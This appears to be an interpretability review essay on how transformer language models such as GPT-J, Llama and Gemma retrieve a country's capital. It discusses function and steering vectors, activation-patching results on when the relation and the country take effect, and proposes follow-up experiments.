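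For capitals, Merullo and colleagues (2023) proposed an even simpler mechanism, in which the model adds a task vector to its representation of the country. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the word arithmetic Paris − France + Poland = Warsaw (the paper prints the first two terms in the wrong order). The antonym argument against fixed offsets doesn't apply here, because the task only maps countries to capitals, not capitals to countries. A plot of GPT-2 Medium's 22nd layer also shows that adding the task vector moves the vectors for countries close to those for their capitals.

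This offset can't be Todd's function vector, since it works best in late layers, where function vectors have almost no effect. But the function vector could still cause a later layer to write the offset in the same run. To test this, an experimenter could inject the function vector at layer 9 of GPT-J and check whether the later MLPs then write something similar to Merullo's offset.

#### A theory of the arithmetic

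Bu and colleagues also prove that training can produce this kind of arithmetic in a simplified one-layer transformer. They represent each task by a vector a, and the detail that distinguishes one answer from another by a perpendicular vector b. A country is roughly 0.1a + b and its capital is a + b. If a and b have length 1, the cosine between the country and its capital is 0.77. Adding a to the country gives 1.1a + b, which has a cosine of 0.999 with the right capital and only 0.05 with the wrong one, a − b.

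In their model, the transformer learns to retrieve *a* from the prompt when it is trained on question-and-answer sentences, but memorises the details of individual pairs when it is trained on bare lists of word pairs. This suggests one reason why a model trained on ordinary text might develop a reusable representation of "capital of".

The theory assumes that Paris and France already share the component b, so it doesn't explain how the model links Paris to France. It also allows each task only two possible details, b and −b, whereas Todd's dataset has 197 countries. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some factual tasks with one-token answers.

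### The relation takes effect before the country

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured when the relation and the subject each begin to control the answer. One prompt, the receiver, could be "The capital of France is". Agarwal replaced its last-token state at one layer with the state from a second prompt, the donor, and checked whether the answer changed:

- To test the relation, the donor asks for the official language of France. The relation has transferred if the model answers "French".
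- To test the country, the donor asks for the capital of Japan. The country has transferred if the model answers "Tokyo".

Agarwal tested every other layer. The table shows the first layer where transfer succeeded more than 40% of the time at both that layer and the next one tested.

| Model | Layers in total | Relation | Country or other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
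| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

These figures average over several kinds of prompt, including capitals, plurals and past tenses. The relation came first in every model at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap shrinks from 12 layers to 4 when the threshold rises from 40% to 50%.

In another test, the donor prompt differed in both country and relation, asking for the official language of Japan. At the best middle layer in each model, the model answered the receiver prompt about France's capital with "French" 79–86% of the time and "Japanese" at most 11% of the time. (These figures also include the other kinds of prompt.) The middle-layer state therefore carried the relation but almost nothing about the donor's country. This is good evidence that models separate relation from country in ordinary sentences,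 without worked examples or averaging over countries.

In late layers, the same test usually gave "Japanese". Agarwal counts this as a transfer of the country, but "Japanese" is the donor's complete answer. If only the country had transferred, the model should have answered "Tokyo", which Agarwal doesn't count separately. The test with the capital of Japan is ambiguous too, because a state containing either "Japan" or "Tokyo" would produce "Tokyo". So the late layers in the table may be where the answer reaches the last token, and the country may get there earlier.

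Agarwal also copied the state at the country's own position. In early and middle layers, this transferred the country 90–100% of the time, compared with about 2.4% for copying the last-token state. In late layers, the success rates were 2–4% at the country's position and 88–97% at the last token. Agarwal concludes that the delay is in moving the information, not in the knowledge.

Replacing the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" near the first layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the early success doesn't show that the model has already looked up a capital. The later drop is more informative, because once replacing the country's state no longer changes the answer, the information needed for the answer must already have been copied to later positions. In Llama-3-8B, this happens at about layers 20–22.

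### What happens at the country's position

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how much processing the subject needs. They froze the subject's state after a given layer, so that every later layer received the same state at that position, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and the model still answered correctly. Averaged over 2,000 factual prompts per model, this was layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, although some facts needed up to 20 layers.

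They then looked for layers the subject could skip. They gave the skipped layers the state of a different subject, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel, and passed the real subject's state from each remaining layer to the next. Most facts needed several layers, but not always consecutive ones. The subject could skip at least one layer for 33% of the facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen.

For about 80% of the facts, the search also found a second, usually deeper, set of layers that worked. On average, these alternatives ended at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues argue that models spread a fact over several layers and can retrieve it in more than one way. If so, editing an MLP could change a fact because the MLP performs a necessary step, even if the model doesn't store the fact there. The researchers don't know whether models use the alternative routes in normal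 runs.

Hochman and colleagues' results don't rule out part of the lookup happening at other positions, because freezing the subject's state doesn't stop later layers from working there. They say that the attribute is fully available once the subject needs no further processing. But the frozen state might contain "Paris", or it might only identify France well enough for later layers to find the capital at the last token.

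#### How the relation selects an attribute

The relation could select an attribute by changing which attention heads read the subject. Niwa and colleagues tested this on facts that change over time, with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation had a much larger effect than changing the year on how the last token's attention to the subject was spread across heads. The heads most sensitive to the relation also helped produce the right answer.

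This suggests how the same function vector could lead to a different answer for each country. Adding it at the last token changes the queries that later attention heads compute there, so those heads could extract the capital from whichever country is in the prompt. Niwa and colleagues didn't use function vectors, so this link is a hypothesis.

The model can also adjust the subject's state before the last token attends to it. When Niwa and colleagues copied the state at a subject's last token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the answer shifted towards the one that was right for the first year. The probabilities of answers for other years hardly changed. A general "year" vector estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject.

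In "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the country, so the state at "France" may already depend on it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a strong effect of this kind in a diffusion model, where every position can attend to every other. When the subject's first-layer attention was restricted to the relation words, 84% of that attention's effect remained. In the models discussed here, a position can't attend to later words, so in "France's capital is", the state at "France" can't depend on the relation. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the subject first.

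Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the relation reaches the last token from the subject. They trained a classifier to tell five relations apart from the outputs of individual heads just before the answer. Its accuracy was about 90%, compared with 20% for guessing. When it could use only what the heads took from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. This figure may still overstate how much the model merges the relation with the subject, because the subject alone is a clue to the relation, as when a person is more likely than a country to have a spouse.

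### The capital vector in GPT-J

The capital vector was the most accurate of GPT-J's six main function vectors on zero-shot prompts, at 83.2%. Todd and colleagues also tested it on sentence openings that don't ask for a capital. They tested the other tasks in much the same way, but allowed five tokens for the answer instead of ten.

| Sentence opening | GPT-J alone | With the capital vector |
|---|---|---|
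| A couple of years ago I visited x, and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of x, | 7.4% | 72.4% |

For travel to Saint Lucia, GPT-J recommended the Pitons, a group of mountains. Adding the vector changed the recommendation to Castries, the capital. For Italy, the recommendation changed from Florence to Rome, which the output went on to describe as the largest city in the world. The prompts supply only the country, so the vector must cause the model to name the capital. The Italian example also shows that the vector does more than change the type of answer, since GPT-J had already named a city without it.

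Part of the vector's effect may still come from promoting city names. The vector rebuilt from its top 100 decoded words kept 70% of the original's accuracy, compared with 10% for antonyms. If the vector raises the probability of many cities, the country in the prompt may be enough for the model to pick the right one. This would be much harder for antonyms, where almost any word could be an answer.

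One could test this by dividing the countries by whether the first token of their capital is among those 100 words. If the rebuilt vector works mainly by promoting these words, it should be much more accurate for the countries whose capitals are on the list. Similar accuracy on both groups would suggest that it also carries information about the relation.

The drop from 58.1% to 29.0% when the rebuilt vector matched all 50,000 words could be noise. But if both figures are averages over five runs, as in the paper's main experiments, the drop is about 2.7 standard errors and may well be real. A poorer match probably doesn't explain it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was lower for capitals (0.0019) than for antonyms (0.0137), yet the rebuilt antonym vector kept 82% of the original accuracy. A more likely explanation is that the two rebuilt vectors differ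 in length, which the search doesn't control. Rescaling both to the length of the original would show whether length matters.

### The capital vector in Llama 3.1 8B

Nadaf describes the country and capital task in base Llama 3.1 8B as the most dramatic case of steering without a readable answer. Adding a mean-difference vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. The table compares this model with the other five.

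| Model | No vector | Five examples, no vector | With vector, average over templates | With vector, best template | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 88% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14% | 86% | 92.0% | 98% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, base | 42% | 100% | 93.0% | 98% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | 53% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.2% |
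| Mistral 7B, base | 14% | 18% | 24.0% | 48% | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 2% | 10% | 26.5% | 54% | 5.6% |

The 88% is a best case, from 44 correct answers out of 50 with the most successful of eight templates, "country_capital: {X} →", at the best layer and scaling factor. The average over all eight templates was 66.5%. Accuracy was only 22% with "{X}'s capital city is", where the country comes first. Word order can't be the whole reason, because "For the country {X}, the capital is" also puts the country first and reached 84%.

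All eight templates also name the relation, so here too the vector may mainly cue the model to give a short answer immediately.

#### Why the lens and the probe disagree

The lens score of 5.6% is suspiciously low. The lens gives the model's own prediction at the last layer, so the score there means that the right capital was in the top ten for the equivalent of only five of 90 countries. The same test on Gemma's base version found 93.3% of the capitals. Agarwal's experiments also used the sentence "The capital of {X} is" with Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, and they depend on the model naming capitals.

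The results from Nadaf's trained probe point to a possible cause. The probe scored 39.6% at layer 2, against 12.5% for the control. Every country has its own capital, so the test answers, as with synonyms and plurals, did not appear in the training set. The probe could be correct only when a capital began with the same token as a capital in the training set.

This should rarely happen if most capitals are single tokens, and in both Gemma models the probe's score was zero. The higher score in Llama suggests that many of the answer tokens were short prefixes shared by several names. As in the first-letter task, the test may have looked for the token without a leading space while the model predicted the token with one. Checking which tokens the test accepted would settle this.

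The probe may also have used the spelling of the country. Several capitals start with the same letters as their country, as in Mexico and Mexico City or Tunisia and Tunis. The control probe doesn't rule this out, because shuffling the answers removes the shared spelling. The score of 39.6% is therefore weak evidence for Nadaf's conclusion that Llama holds the capital in its earliest layers. That conclusion would also be hard to reconcile with Agarwal's results, in which copying an early last-token state almost never transferred the country or its answer.

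The Mistral scores need checking too. It would be surprising if a model with seven billion parameters could name only 10–18% of capitals after five examples, so the prompts or the scoring may be wrong.

### Where the recall happens

The evidence supports a rough order of events for a prompt such as "The capital of France is". The early layers process the country at its own position. The relation takes effect at the last token by the middle layers, and information about the country reaches the last token later. It is still unclear whether this information is the name "Paris" or a description of France from which later layers work out the capital. Both may happen, since Hochman and colleagues found several routes to the same fact.

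This order would explain why a function vector for capitals works in early layers and fails in late ones. The vector has to be present when the attention heads read the country. If it is added later, they may already have extracted the wrong information. In Agarwal's two Llama models, the country takes effect about 63% of the way through the network. Function vectors stop working at a similar relative depth in Llama 2 13B and 70B. This similarity is some evidence for the explanation, but the models and tasks differ. Measuring both depths in one model, using only capitals, would be a much better test.

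### The missing experiment

Agarwal has already varied the relation and the country independently and copied hidden states layer by layer. A further experiment would need to separate the country from the answer, include the relation's own position, and test whether a function vector acts through the same steps.

The prompts should cover countries whose capital, language and currency the model can name, with answers that begin with different tokens. Each should appear in two word orders, such as "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is". The experimenter would then take a donor that asks for the language of Japan and copy its state into a receiver that asks for the capital of France. This should be done at every layer and separately at the country, the relation word and the last token. There are four answers to count:

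| Answer | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|
| Paris | Nothing that changed the answer |
| French | The relation |
| Tokyo | The country |
| Japanese | Both the relation and the country, or the finished answer |

Comparing two word orders would show whether the model merges the relation into the country's state. "France's capital is" and "France's language is" begin identically, so the state at "France" must be the same in both. Copying the state at "Japan" from "Japan's language is" into the state at "France" in "France's capital is" can therefore transfer only the country, and the answer should be "Tokyo". If the same swap from "The language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is" gives "Japanese", the state at "Japan" must also have carried the relation.

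To find out what "Japanese" means at the last token, the experimenter could copy the state, then subtract a language vector and add a capital vector at the next layer. If the output changed to "Tokyo", that would show that the state still held the country in a usable form. An unchanged output would be less informative, because the answer might already be complete or the vector might have been added too late.

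The last part would use a bare query, "France", with an injected capital vector. The experimenter would block the last token's attention to "France" for a few layers at a time after the injection. If the vector works by making attention heads copy information from the country token, accuracy should fall sharply when the layers where this happens are blocked, and the model might name another capital. If accuracy stays high whichever layers are blocked, the last token probably held enough information about France before the injection. Repeating the test with language and currency vectors would show whether different relations use different heads and layers.
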